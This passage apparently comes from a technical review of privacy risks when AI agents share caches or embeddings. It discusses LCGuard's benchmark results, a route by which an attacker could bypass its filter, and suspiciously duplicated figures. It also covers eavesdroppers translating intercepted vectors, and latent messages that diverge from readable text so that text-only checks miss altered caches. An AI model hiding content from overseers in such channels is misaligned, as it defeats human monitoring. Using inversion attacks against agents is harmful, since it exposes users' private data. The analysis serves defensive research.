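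The table gives results on the PrivacyLens benchmark for four agents in a chain, all using the small model Qwen3-4B. Attack success is the share of cases in which a language model judged the reconstruction equivalent to the private text. Helpfulness is a score from 0 to 1 for the agents' final answer.

| Protection | Attack success | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.871 | 0.780 |
| Training agents to avoid private details in their output | 0.845 | 0.612 |
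| Adding noise to caches | 0.332 | 0.285 |
| LCGuard, each agent trained separately | 0.259 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, all agents trained together | 0.216 | 0.710 |

Training the agents' output barely helped, since the caches still contained the private information. Adding noise protected the information but made the agents far less useful. LCGuard reduced attack success by about three-quarters and lowered helpfulness by only 0.07. Training the filters together worked better, probably because information that is faint in one message can become clearer when an attacker combines several.

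These results apply to the decoders that Asif and colleagues chose. In a separate test, attack success rose from 0.285 with a small decoder to 0.365 with the largest, a Transformer of only four layers. An attacker could train a much larger decoder, or prompt the agents' own model to repeat what it had received.

The filter's design gives another reason for doubt. It changes a key K to

K′ = K + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(K)),

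where LN rescales the key, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices. It treats values in the same way. The middle step has only a quarter as many numbers as the key, so the correction can change the key in at most a quarter of its directions. The other three-quarters pass through untouched. An attacker who got hold of W₂ could discard the altered part and train a decoder on the rest. The decoders in the experiments could in principle have learned to do this themselves, so the large drop in attack success may partly reflect how they were trained.

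The reported figures also have problems. For two of the models, LLaMA-8B and Qwen3-8B, the attack-success and helpfulness scores in the chain experiments are identical to three decimal places on two benchmarks, for all five methods. This is very unlikely to happen by chance. The test with larger decoders is labelled Qwen3-4B, but its figures match those for Qwen3-8B. Other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the exact size of the improvement.

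### Translation between agents that use different models

All the agents in the LCGuard experiments used the same model, and Asif and colleagues leave systems that mix models to future work. Agents from different companies would often have incompatible vectors. Ioannides and colleagues propose a translation layer, inspired by vec2vec, that would map every agent's capability embeddings into one shared space. They cite the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis as its basis, but they haven't built the complete system.

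A registry wouldn't normally need unpaired translation. The example encoders, GTR, GTE and Granite, are all public, so the registry's operator could embed the same texts with each and fit a matrix to translate between them, as FedBridge does. This would take less compute than vec2vec and avoid its failed training runs. Whoever ran the translation layer could also read the vectors of every agent that joined.

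None of the agent research described here tests unpaired translation on vectors that agents exchange, and possibly nobody has. Such a test would matter most for the case of an eavesdropper who intercepts vectors from a private encoder. Some conditions would favour the attack. The collection in the SemDHT experiments had 39,529 real service descriptions, more than the roughly 26,000 vectors per encoder that mini-vec2vec used, and public descriptions of similar services would make a good reference collection. But many service descriptions are nearly interchangeable, which could make exact matching hard.

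The unpaired methods are less suited to hidden states and caches. Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec translate one vector per text, while a latent message contains many vectors whose content depends on layer and position. Murphy and Brostow's results with steering vectors suggest that different language models have related internal spaces, but the two researchers used known pairs to find the rotation between those spaces. Dong and colleagues' poor results with related models also show that a small mismatch can spoil the recovery of exact tokens.

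### When sharing vectors is reasonable

Exchanging vectors has advantages. In one of Asif and colleagues' tests, agents that shared raw caches finished 4.1 times as fast as agents that exchanged text, and with LCGuard they were still 3.6 times as fast. FedBridge lets organisations search together without changing encoders or giving partners their whole collections.

The speed advantage depends on where the agents run. Liu points out that sending a latent message pays off only if

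t_saved > t_setup + S/B + t_align + t_inject,

where S is the size of the message, B is the speed of the connection, and the other terms are the time saved by skipping text and the time spent preparing, converting and loading the message. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token cache from Llama-2-7B takes up about 524 megabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than four seconds, while the text would fit in a few kilobytes. Full caches therefore make most sense between agents on the same machine or in the same data centre, where one organisation usually controls both ends.

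A sensible test for sharing an embedding is whether the owner would give the recipient the text itself. If the text is public, or the recipient already has a right to read it, sharing the vector adds little risk, provided everyone protects copies and logs as they would the text. If the recipient is entitled only to an answer, the owner should keep the vectors and send the answer.

In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose rules to limit what agents disclose in written messages. Before an agent sends anything, the application lists several possible disclosures, and the system picks the least revealing one that is enough for the task. For example, a meeting coordinator would get a free time slot but not be told why other times are unavailable. A monitoring program also enforces limits on each message's purpose, recipient, lifetime, forwarding, logging and storage.

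These rules are harder to apply to vectors, because the program can't easily check which facts a vector contains. The owner can instead apply the rules to the text before embedding it, so that the vector for the coordinator comes only from "Tuesday at 3 is free". That doesn't work for a cache if the model has already processed the private calendar. The agent would have to start a fresh context containing only the permitted text.

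Liu recommends that agents in different organisations exchange either text or a latent message paired with a short readable one, using cryptography to link the two. People can read the text to check what the agents are doing, but the latent message may not match it. Liu cites experiments in which checks on the text alone missed altered caches. A digital signature can show that nobody changed a cache in transit, but a dishonest sender can also sign a harmful cache.
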